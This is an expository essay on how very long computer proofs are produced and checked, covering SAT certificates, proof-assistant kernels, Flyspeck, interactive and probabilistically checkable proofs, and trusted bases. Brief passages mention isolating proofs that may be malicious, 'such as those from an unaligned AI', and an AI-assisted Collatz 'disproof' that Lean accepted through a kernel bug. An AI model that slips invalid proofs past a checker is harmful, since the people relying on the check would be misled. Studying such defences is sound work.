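The number f(5, 5) is very large. In the first two rows of the function, f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2<sup>x</sup>. In the third, f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

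First-order logic allows statements about all objects but not about all properties of objects. The direct first-order proof applies the last premise once for every number up to f(5, 5). Intermediate lemmas shorten the proof, but Boolos showed that the number of symbols would still be at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could store this proof, so a checker would be useless.

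In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties, the proof takes about a page. A number is *inductive* if it has every property that 1 has and that x + 1 has whenever x does. The number 1 is inductive, and adding 1 to an inductive number gives another. Induction, first on n and then on x, shows that f(n, x) is inductive whenever n and x are. So f(5, 5) is inductive. D is one of the properties in the definition, so f(5, 5) has it.

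The short proof assumes more than the long one would, because the reader has to accept that "inductive" describes a genuine property. Few mathematicians would object, and proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle allow this reasoning.

### Pigeons, holes and definitions

A proof can also become much shorter without new assumptions if the rules permit definitions. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes without at least two sharing a hole. A proof by induction takes a few lines.

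Propositional logic has no numbers and no induction, only variables that are true or false, so the pigeonhole principle needs a separate proof for each number of pigeons. Each pair of a pigeon and a hole has a variable that is true if the pigeon sits in that hole. The conditions are clauses, which are alternatives joined by "or". Some clauses require each pigeon to sit somewhere, and the others forbid two pigeons to share a hole. Ten pigeons and nine holes give 90 variables and 415 clauses. A proof of the principle derives a contradiction from these clauses.

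Resolution is a proof system with a single rule: from "x or A" and "not x or B", infer "A or B". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of resolution steps needed to prove the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. No prover limited to this rule can avoid that growth.

Extended resolution also permits new variables as abbreviations, such as x for "a and b". The computer scientist Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that about n<sup>4</sup> steps are enough with these variables. His proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Suppose the last pigeon sits in hole 3. If another pigeon sits in the last hole, the proof moves it to hole 3, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. The remaining n pigeons now sit in n − 1 holes, still with at most one in each. New variables describe this arrangement, and the proof repeats the process until two pigeons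 have to share one hole.

Plain resolution doesn't allow a name for the new arrangement, so the whole proof has to be written in terms of the original one. Nobody has found a comparable lower bound for extended resolution. So when a proof in a system that permits definitions is long, we usually don't know whether a shorter one exists.

### What a SAT solver hands over

A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of clauses and looks for a way to make all of them true. If it finds one, the solution is its own certificate, and usually a small one. For example, *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) splits the numbers from 1 to 207 into five lists so that no list contains two different numbers together with their sum. A program can confirm this by checking the 10,609 pairs of different numbers whose sum is at most 207. These five short lists refute a conjecture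 from the 1950s, which Heule still cited in *Schur Number Five* (2017), that such lists could go no further than 196.

If there is no solution, the certificate has to exclude every possibility. Here is a small case with three variables:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c

A certificate for it needs only two more lines:

5. a (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4)

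To test line 5, the checker assumes "not a". Clause 1 then has only one alternative left, so b must be true. But clause 2 requires "not b", which is a contradiction, so a must be true. For line 6, the checker uses a, which leaves only c in clause 3 and only "not c" in clause 4, so the four clauses can't all be true. This method of repeatedly looking for clauses with a single alternative left is called unit propagation. It involves no guessing, and the hints in brackets list the clauses to use, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

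Large certificates work in the same way. The solver records the clauses it learns during the search until it reaches a contradiction. Common formats are DRAT, which leaves out the hints, and LRAT, which includes them. Both also permit some clauses that don't follow from earlier ones, such as definitions, provided that adding them cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) states that DRAT proofs are as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial change in length.

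The pigeonhole principle has a short DRAT proof, but a solver may not find it. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) generated a 63-megabyte certificate for ten pigeons and nine holes. He had switched off the solver's option to introduce new variables, which his tool does not support. A command in Lean's mathematical library, which turns each line of a certificate into part of an ordinary formal proof, ran out of memory on this certificate.

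### From 200 terabytes to two petabytes

Three positive whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = c<sup>2</sup>, as 3, 4 and 5 do. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that they can't. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but no division works once 7,825 is included.

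The translation into clauses gives each number a variable for the part it belongs to, and each triple two clauses that together prevent its members from all being in the same part. A naive search would have to try more than 10<sup>2355</sup> divisions of the numbers up to 7,825. The solver instead split the problem into a million cases, then split those again into billions, and learned clauses that ruled out many divisions at once. This took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores. The solver's default way of choosing cases would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours. The size of such a proof therefore probably depends a good deal on how well the solver splits the problem.

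The certificate for the million cases was almost 200 terabytes long, and a separate proof showed that the cases covered everything. Reading the certificate at a megabyte a day would take about 550,000 years. A program checked it in about 16,000 processor hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) then regenerated the proof and checked a more detailed, 389-terabyte version with a program that had itself been formally proved correct. This took 2,608 days of processor time but at most 67 megabytes of memory, because the program did not have to hold the whole proof at once.

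The formal checks on this result covered the solver's output, which is enough to make errors in the solver harmless, but they assumed that the translation into clauses was correct. People had to read the 19 lines of C code that produced the translation. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) therefore overstates what was checked when it says that the entire proof was formally verified, including the correctness of the solving method.

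A year later, Heule settled a problem that goes back to Issai Schur. The goal is to colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a given number of colours, going as far as possible without giving any a, b and a + b the same colour, where a and b may be equal. With two colours, one can get as far as 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

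With five colours, the answer is 160. Proving that 161 is impossible took 14 years of processor time, during which the solvers learned 11 trillion clauses. The proof takes up 2.18 petabytes even when compressed, and is about ten times as large as the Pythagorean triples proof in the same format. A formally verified checker accepted it after almost 16 more years of processor time, but again nobody formally verified the dozen lines of C that translate the problem into clauses.

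Szeider's 2026 work involves less data but turns certificates into theorems in Lean. His largest run concerned the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solvers produced 174 terabytes of certificates for its 312,418 cases. Lean checked them as they arrived, without storing any, and every check succeeded. Szeider nevertheless does not claim the final theorem from this run, because an early version of his tool recorded the results as axioms that could not all be true together. Repairing this would mean solving every case again.

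Szeider's largest complete theorem is that 312 is the smallest n for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to n in red and blue contains three equally spaced red numbers or eighteen equally spaced blue ones. This van der Waerden number, w(2;3,18), was already known from a 2010 computation. Szeider also proved in Lean that the translation into clauses is correct, which human readers had to check for themselves in the two earlier proofs.

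| Result | Size of the certificates | Checked by | Translation into clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | almost 200 TB | an ordinary checker, then a formally verified one | 19 lines of C |
| Schur number five, 2017 | 2,180 TB, compressed | a formally verified checker | a dozen lines of C |
| Empty hexagon, run of 2026 | 174 TB | Lean, without a final theorem | taken from an earlier formal proof |
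| w(2;3,18) = 312, 2026 | 25.9 TB | Lean | proved correct in Lean |

### How far can they be compressed?

Heule and colleagues shrank their 200-terabyte proof to 14 terabytes with standard compression methods, but published only a 68-gigabyte list of how the solver split the problem into cases. Anyone can feed the list to the solver and regenerate the full proof, but this takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the result takes another 16,000. So they made the proof easier to distribute without reducing the number of steps. Szeider kept no certificates at all for w(2;3,18), so anyone who doubts the result has to repeat 4,045 hours of solving.

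*Truth Without Comprehension* gives a compressed size of about 70 gigabytes for the Schur number five proof. This looks like a mix-up with the Pythagorean triples proof, since Heule's figure of 2.18 petabytes for Schur number five is already a compressed size.

Lemmas shorten a proof in a more useful way. Stephen Wolfram's machine-found proof is small enough to show how much they save. It starts from a single axiom, ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c, where a·b means "not both a and b". Anyone can confirm that the axiom is true of this operation by checking eight cases. The hard part is deriving the rest of Boolean algebra from it, which takes 307 steps.

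In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram focuses on one intermediate result, that a·b = b·a. Its proof has 104 steps if each lemma is proved once and then reused. Without lemmas, it takes 83,314 applications of the axiom, about 800 times as many steps, and the formulas grow to a size of 63,245 before they shrink again. Wolfram still can't understand the shorter proof.

He also tried to shorten the proof. The 1,341 proofs of small theorems that he generated all share 49 lemmas. Adding these as axioms cuts the proof of a·b = b·a to 51 lemmas, but he found it no easier to follow. For another theorem, two well-chosen lemmas cut a proof from 56 steps to 9, but even those were remarkably hard to follow. The language models he consulted didn't help, though models from January 2025 are poor evidence of what current ones could do.

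Wolfram suspects that there is no explanation and that the theorem "just happens to be true". He may be right, but his failed attempts are weak evidence, and he has no lower bound on the length of the proof. His own experiments show that the prover often misses the shortest proof. For 5,062 lemmas that can be derived in two steps, it most often took four steps and in one case fifteen. This also counts against a suggestion in *Truth Without Comprehension* that AI provers may be producing proofs that can hardly be shortened. The paper appeals to the speed-up theorems, but those establish only that some theorems have no short proof in a given system. The proofs a machine finds could still be much longer than necessary.

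Part of the Pythagorean triples proof can be condensed enough for a person to follow. Heule and colleagues examined the valid ways of dividing the numbers up to 7,824 into two parts, and found that choosing the part for 2,520 determines where 2,304 numbers must go. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always together in one part, and 625 and 7,800 are together in the other. Since 5,180<sup>2</sup> + 5,865<sup>2</sup> and 625<sup>2</sup> + 7,800<sup>2</sup> both equal 7,825<sup>2</sup>, adding 7,825 would complete a Pythagorean triple in either part. This explains the last step, but only the computation shows why those four numbers must be placed that way.

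Benzmüller (2019), in *What is a proof?*, says of a short, intuitive proof that "there might be none". Heule and colleagues conjecture that if the whole numbers from 1 to n are divided into any fixed number of parts, one part must contain a Pythagorean triple once n is large enough. They speculate that this could be true even if the general statement has no proof from the standard axioms of set theory, because each number of parts could require its own enormous case analysis, with the size of these analyses growing too fast.

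## How can a proof be checked without a human reading it?

A machine can check a proof by testing every step with a small program, as proof assistants do, but this takes at least as long as reading the whole proof. A machine can also ask whoever holds the proof random questions and check only the answers. This can be far quicker, but it leaves a small, known chance of accepting a false claim.

### How a kernel accepts a step

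A proof assistant contains a lot of code for displaying formulas, searching libraries and suggesting the next step, but only the kernel determines what counts as a theorem. One way to enforce this is the LCF architecture, named after a proof assistant that Robin Milner built in the 1970s. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, traces it to a shortage of memory. Milner's first version stored every proof in full, on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. His next version stored the theorems without the steps used to prove them.

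Such a program has a special type of data called "theorem". The kernel contains one function for each rule of the logic, and the programming language prevents any other code from creating data of this type. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes two theorems. If they have the forms "if A, then B" and "A", it returns B as a new theorem, and otherwise it returns an error. The rest of the program can store theorems and pass them to the kernel. Every theorem in memory was therefore derived from the axioms by the rules, even though no record of the derivation remains.

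HOL Light, a proof assistant built in this way, has ten rules and three axioms. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) puts HOL Light's kernel at a few hundred lines of code, which a person can read in a day or two.

### One theorem in Lean

Lean works differently. It builds the complete formal proof as a single expression, and the kernel tests whether that expression proves the statement. Here is a short theorem, which says that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P:

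```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, h is a proof of "P and Q", and the theorem promises a proof of "Q and P". The lines after it are tactics, which are instructions to small programs that build proofs. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two parts, Q and P. The next two lines prove these parts from the right and left halves of h. Lean runs the tactics and assembles this expression:

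```
fun P Q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The kernel receives the expression and the statement, but not the tactics. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so modus ponens amounts to applying a function to an input. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, describes a simplified version of the language with only six kinds of expression, among them variables, named constants, functions and applications of functions. The kernel knows what to do with each kind, and works through the example as follows:

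1. It notes that h is a proof of "P and Q".
2. The constant `And.right` turns a proof of "A and B" into a proof of B. The kernel matches A with P and B with Q, so `And.right h` proves Q.
3. In the same way, `And.left h` proves P.
4. The constant `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". Its inputs here prove Q and P, so the result proves "Q and P".
5. The kernel compares this with the statement. They match, so it accepts `swap`, and later proofs may use it.

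If a faulty tactic had put the two halves in the wrong order, the expression would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it.

None of this depends on where the expression came from, so the programs that search for proofs can be complicated and unreliable. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, gives the example of expanding (x + y)<sup>3</sup>. A proof from the axioms of algebra is long because it has to reorder eight terms and move their brackets, applying one law at a time, but a tactic does it in one line. Another tactic, `polyrith`, sends an algebra problem to a different program over the internet and has Lean check the answer. A third uses a large language model.

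### The de Bruijn criterion

Someone who also distrusts the kernel can write their own checker, provided the proof assistant outputs the complete proof and its rules are simple enough. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, call this the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968. A proof assistant meets the criterion if a small, independent program can check its proofs. The proofs can be many megabytes long, as long as the checker is short enough for a mathematician to inspect.

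The LCF architecture does not meet this criterion by itself, because it discards the proof steps. A sceptic gets the theorem but no certificate, and so has to trust the kernel. Paulson thinks this is a reasonable trade-off, because proofs have grown as fast as computers and storing them can still easily use up all the memory. But programmers can modify an LCF system to record its steps when someone wants them.

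Lean can export its proofs, and several people have written checkers for them. Carneiro wrote one in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. He concedes that a checker in another language would be more independent. According to ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, writing a checker is "not an afternoon project", but a dedicated amateur could do it.

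The Lean reference manual recommends a stricter procedure for proofs that may be malicious, such as those from an unaligned AI. A person writes the theorem statement on a trusted machine. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it, and replays it with Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both. The same procedure is appropriate for a proof that arrives on a disk from a proving bot.

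Independent checkers also help with older results. Buzzard notes that one can run Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem through a separate checker, and if that checker accepts the proof, a mistake in Coq's kernel would no longer matter. Someone who also doubts the compiler or the processor can write another checker and run it on another machine.

### Short proofs that take long to check

Most steps are quick to check because each refers to only a few earlier lines, so checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. A checker that tests a million steps a second would finish a billion in about 17 minutes. It also needs enough memory to keep each result until the last step that uses it.

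A single step can still take a lot of computation to check if it contains a calculation, such as 13,338 × 3,145,727 = 41,957,706,726. A formal proof could spell out the multiplication digit by digit. But many systems adopt what Barendregt and Wiedijk, who give this example, call the Poincaré Principle, which says that an equation needs no proof if an algorithm can confirm it. In Lean, the proof of this equation is the single word `rfl`, for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel then has to calculate that the two sides are the same number.

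How long this takes depends on how the kernel represents numbers. The textbook definition builds every number from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, so reaching the product would take almost 42 billion additions. Lean's kernel therefore includes fast arithmetic for large numbers.

The length of a proof is thus a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Boolos's function from the previous section gives an extreme example. The number f(3, 6), a tower of six twos, ends in the digit 6. In principle, a kernel could check a one-word proof of this by calculating the number and looking at its last digit, but no computer could finish the calculation. A kernel can immediately check a somewhat longer proof, which uses the fact that the exponent is a multiple of 4, so f(3, 6) is a power of 16, and all powers of 16 end in 6.

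Letting the kernel do computations makes proofs much shorter, but it also makes the kernel more complicated. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that this strains the de Bruijn criterion, but they consider it justified because the basic steps of computation are as simple as those of logic. However, Carneiro reports that Lean's developers introduced some errors when they extended the kernel to make it faster, while he knows of none in the previous version's simpler kernel.

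### The Kepler conjecture

Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, may have taken more effort than any other test of complete checking so far. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees of his original proof with Samuel Ferguson, which relied on three large computer calculations, became exhausted and quit. In a letter reprinted by the National Academies, the editor told him that the referees had "run out of energy" and would not be able to certify the proof in future either.

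The referees had found no serious mistake. According to a report that Hales and colleagues quote, they tested many specific claims in detail and found them essentially correct every time. But the proof was too long for them to test everything, so an error could remain in the parts they hadn't tested. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof with a disclaimer, which it has since removed.

Hales announced the formal proof project, Flyspeck, in 2003, partly out of frustration with the delay. It was finished in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimate that a person needs a week to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, Flyspeck's 300-page text would take one person about six years. The real figure was over three times as high, which is unsurprising because the project also had to formalise the calculations, and Hales kept rewriting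 the mathematics as he went.

The proof first reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its neighbours. It represents each possible arrangement of neighbours as a planar graph, lists all the graphs that a counterexample could have, and rules them out one by one. The last step uses systems of linear inequalities, and the whole argument relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear ones. These are the times that the Flyspeck team reports for checking the parts:

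| Part | Proof assistant | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Text, apart from the calculations | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| List of 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | less than a day |
| 43,078 systems of linear inequalities | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

An untrusted program can do the hard part of proving that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Hales and colleagues give a small example with three conditions, x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Multiplying the second condition by 1.42 and adding it to the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But x ≥ 5 implies 2.42x ≥ 12.1, so no x and y satisfy all three. The multiplier 1.42 is the certificate. In Flyspeck, ordinary software found the multipliers by approximate arithmetic, another program adjusted them until the variables cancelled exactly, and HOL Light only had to multiply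 and add.

The nonlinear inequalities took so much longer because HOL Light proves every piece of arithmetic from its axioms instead of using the processor's built-in operations. The method is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers. Suppose the task is to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On this range, arctan x is at most 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which is not good enough. Splitting the range at 1.5 helps:

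- From 1 to 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.99, so the difference is at least 0.01.
- From 1.5 to 2, it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39.

Flyspeck used a more refined version that needs fewer pieces, but the work is divided in the same way. An ordinary program searches for good places to split, and HOL Light does the arithmetic for the pieces. Hales says that his own program, which used the processor's arithmetic, needed about ten hours for inequalities that then took HOL Light 5,000 hours. Complete checking took about 500 times as long, even after Alexey Solovyev, who formalised this part, had put a great deal of effort into speeding it up.

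Search can also take up much of the time needed to rerun a finished proof, because the tactics search for their steps again on every run. HOL Light takes five hours to check Flyspeck's main text by running the tactics, but replaying a recording of only the elementary steps took 40 minutes. The team also replayed the recording in another proof assistant, HOL Zero. A second group rechecked the nonlinear inequalities on its own computers in 9,370 processor-hours and got the same results.

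The check had to combine results from separate sessions and from two proof assistants. HOL Light discards the steps of its proofs, so one session cannot import a theorem from another without proving it again. The team had proved the nonlinear inequalities in many parallel sessions, and needed a modified version of HOL Light to combine them. The list of graphs came from Isabelle, and someone translated its statement into HOL Light by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. Later experiments suggested that HOL Light could itself check the list in about 3,000 hours.

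The team corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in the technically hardest part of the original text. They also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. The bug had not affected the original proof, but it had caused an early draft of the new one to miss two graphs. The formal proof shows that the theorem is true, which the referees could not do, but because it follows the new version, it doesn't show that the original proof was correct.

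### Checking by random questions

The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof in effect made spot checks. Spot checks are weak evidence that an ordinary proof is correct, because if one step in a billion is wrong, a reader who tests a thousand steps at random has only a one in a million chance of finding it. They become useful if a prover who makes a false claim has to give false answers to almost every question a checker might ask.

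An interactive proof lets a checker with very little computing power verify a claim by questioning a prover that has plenty. The checker may choose its questions at random. An honest prover always convinces the checker of a true claim, while a prover with a false claim almost always fails, whatever answers it gives.

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented around 1990, is the standard example. All calculations in the following version are modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Take g(x, y) = x + 2xy. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. With so few terms, anyone can confirm that 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, but the protocol avoids adding them all up:

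1. The prover sends a polynomial that is supposed to equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The honest answer is X + 3X = 4X. The checker inserts 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which agrees with the claim.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 4X is 20 for X = 5, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends a polynomial for g(5, Y), which is 5 + 10Y. The checker inserts 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as required.
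4. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and gets 5 + 70 = 75. It then calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75 directly. The values match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 5. It can't send 4X, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It has to send a different polynomial, and the checker accepts only straight lines, so say it sends 3X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 1. If the checker picks 1, the prover gets away with the false sum, because its next claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on. If the checker picks 5, the prover is committed to a value of 16 when the true value is 20.

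The prover then needs another false line, which also agrees with the true one for at most one of the checker's possible choices. If the checker picks a value where the lines differ in both rounds, the last comparison shows that the claim is false. The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping in each round, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/101, about 2%.

With 50 variables instead of two, the sum has about 10<sup>15</sup> terms, but the checker needs only 50 rounds and one calculation of g. With the prime 101, the chance of error would be as high as 50/101, so the protocol needs a larger prime. With a prime close to 2<sup>61</sup>, the chance is below 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>.

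Sums like this can express logical claims. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The polynomial for a list of clauses equals 1 for each assignment of true and false that satisfies them all and 0 for every other assignment, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. A prover can therefore convince a checker that the clauses have no solution by showing that the sum is zero modulo a large enough prime, without supplying the kind of certificate that SAT solvers produce.

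The practical limit is the amount of work the prover must do. The prover has to calculate the sums correctly, and for the Pythagorean triples problem a direct calculation would go through all the cases that the SAT solver avoided.

### Rewriting a proof so that spot checks work

The bot already has a proof on its disk, so it would be better to use that than to start again from the claim. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows that this is possible. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof. For a fixed formal system, the theorem guarantees a method of rewriting proofs and a checker with these properties:

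- A proof of n symbols becomes a longer text, whose length is at most some fixed power of n.
- The checker reads the statement, tosses a number of coins proportional to log n, and looks at a fixed number of bits of the text. This number doesn't grow with n.
- If the statement has a proof of n symbols, the correctly rewritten proof always passes.
- If the statement has no such proof, any text fails with a probability of at least 1/2.

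A hundred independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. The checker still reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is.

The rewriting has to spread every error across the whole text, and polynomials do this well. Suppose a proof consists of two numbers, 4 and 7. The line 4 + 3X takes these values at X = 0 and X = 1, and the prover writes down its values at all 101 points from X = 0 to X = 100. If someone changes the second number to 8, the line becomes 4 + 4X, which agrees with the original at X = 0 and differs at the other 100 points. A reader who compared only one number from the two original proofs might pick the one that hadn't changed. In the longer form, comparing the values at one random point reveals the difference with probability 100/101.

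A full proof needs several polynomials of much higher degree, but the prover follows the same idea. It has to:

1. write out the complete formal proof and every step of a checker's run on it;
2. translate the condition that each step is valid into equations between numbers;
3. find polynomials that pass through these numbers, and calculate their values at many additional points.

The checker then tests the equations at random points. It also has to test whether the text comes from polynomials, since a dishonest prover could write down anything. This saves time for the checker but not for the prover, which has to do at least as much work as a complete check. The prover must also fix the whole text before it learns the questions, because otherwise it could make up answers to suit them.

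### Certificates that fit on a page

Cryptography lets the prover fix the text without sending it. The prover applies a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint of the text. It then hashes the fingerprint to derive the "random" questions and publishes the answers, so the prover and the checker no longer need to exchange messages. The result is a small file, called a succinct certificate, that anyone can check at any time.

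However, the guarantee becomes weaker because it now depends on the assumption that nobody can find a weakness in the hash function. The prover can also retry in private until it gets questions it can answer. If each attempt to cheat has a 2% chance of success, the prover needs only about 50 attempts on average, so practical systems have to make that chance far smaller than a live exchange would require.

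Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh (2024) applied this to Lean in *zkPi*, which produces certificates that someone has a Lean proof of a given theorem, without revealing the proof. With a limit of four and a half minutes per theorem, it succeeded for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib. Most of these are ordinary lemmas, and a standard proof checker can handle all of Mathlib, so the method was still far from certifying the proof on the bot's hard disk.

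If the recipient has enough disk space for the proof, running a kernel on it is simpler and leaves less doubt. Succinct certificates would help more when many people want to rely on a check that only one of them has the computing power to run. For instance, a succinct certificate for Szeider's result about w(2;3,18) would let doubters confirm it in moments instead of repeating the computation, but producing one for a calculation of that size would take far more computing than the calculation itself.

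### Should mathematicians accept probabilistic proofs?

The same question had come up earlier with prime numbers. In a test developed by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, a program picks a random number below N and does a calculation that every prime N passes. An odd N that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of the choices. For example, 221, which is 13 × 17, passes with 174 but fails with 137. The chance that an odd non-prime passes 50 independent rounds is at most 1 in 4<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

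Mathematicians use probabilistic primality tests, but they don't regard "N is prime" as proved when N has passed. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good reason for this. Avoiding error can't be the reason, he argued, because many long conventional proofs are more likely to be wrong than 50 rounds of the test. If mathematicians wanted proofs to provide understanding, they would also have to reject those that just work through a large number of cases. Fallis considered several such aims and concluded that none separates all the proofs mathematicians accept from all the probabilistic ones they reject.

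The comparison of error rates is hard to dispute. Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem stood for 11 years, and nobody would put the chance of an overlooked mistake in a 300-page argument at 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, collects similar arguments, including the claim that a proof becomes less likely to be right as it gets longer. That is true when people do the checking, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A kernel applies the same few rules to every step, so a longer proof hardly adds to the risk, apart from rare hardware faults.

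Kenny Easwaran replied to Fallis in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). A conventional proof is transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by going through it, without trusting the person who wrote it. A report of a probabilistic test lacks this property, because the reader has to believe that the author chose the numbers at random. Someone who wanted to pass off 221 as a prime could report that it passes the test with 174 and omit that it fails with 137. Readers can run the test again with their own numbers, but then they rely on their own experiment rather than the published argument.

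In 2011, Fallis agreed that mathematicians' needs as a community matter as well as their individual needs, but he denied that transferability could justify rejecting probabilistic proofs altogether. This seems right. Easwaran has found a real difference, and it is a good reason to prefer a conventional proof when there is one. It is less clear why the difference should count for so much when there is no conventional proof.

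The figure of 1 in 4<sup>50</sup> is the chance that a non-prime passes, not the chance that a number that passed is not prime. This distinction rarely matters when the probability is so small, but it matters a lot with the 2% in the small sum-check example. If a bot makes a thousand false claims and no true ones, about 20 may get through, and every claim the checker accepted will be false.

Barendregt and Wiedijk see no need to lower the standard, since complete checking can handle very large proofs. They have a strong case for the bot's theorem, because a prover that can rewrite a formal proof for spot checks could also hand over the proof itself. Succinct certificates answer part of Easwaran's objection, because readers can recompute the questions from the fingerprint and don't have to trust the prover's choice. But they have to trust the hash function instead, and nobody has proved that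 any hash function is secure.

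## What must be trusted when the checker accepts a proof?

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real one. For a proof in Lean, it consists of the axioms, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the hardware. When a kernel checks every step of a proof, nobody has to rely on random questions or hash functions.

### The axioms

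If a system's axioms contradict each other, every statement has a proof, so even a flawless checker would be worthless. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found such a contradiction in the system from which Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic. Frege's system permitted a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, and such a set would contain itself if and only if it didn't.

Lean has three standard axioms on top of its basic rules:

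- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- People may treat related objects as equal, as they do when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- There is a way to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Most mathematicians use all three without noticing. The main reason to think Lean's logic is consistent is that it has a model in set theory, which means one can read every Lean type as a set in a way that makes the axioms true. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a contradiction in set theory, and mathematicians have used set theory for over a century without finding one.

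### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel has a much worse record than the axioms. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with help from AI, and Lean accepted it.

The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition. The kernel could therefore accept nonsense that led to a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a repair an hour later.

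Nobody was likely to trigger this bug by accident, because Lean normally catches such a definition before it reaches the kernel. A program had to send the definition to the kernel directly. De Moura also stresses that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

Lean had several such bugs that summer. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list fixes for five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five affected even people who used comparator, the recommended tool for untrusted proofs, unless they also ran an external checker. A release on 21 August fixed more problems in the kernel and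 the software around it.

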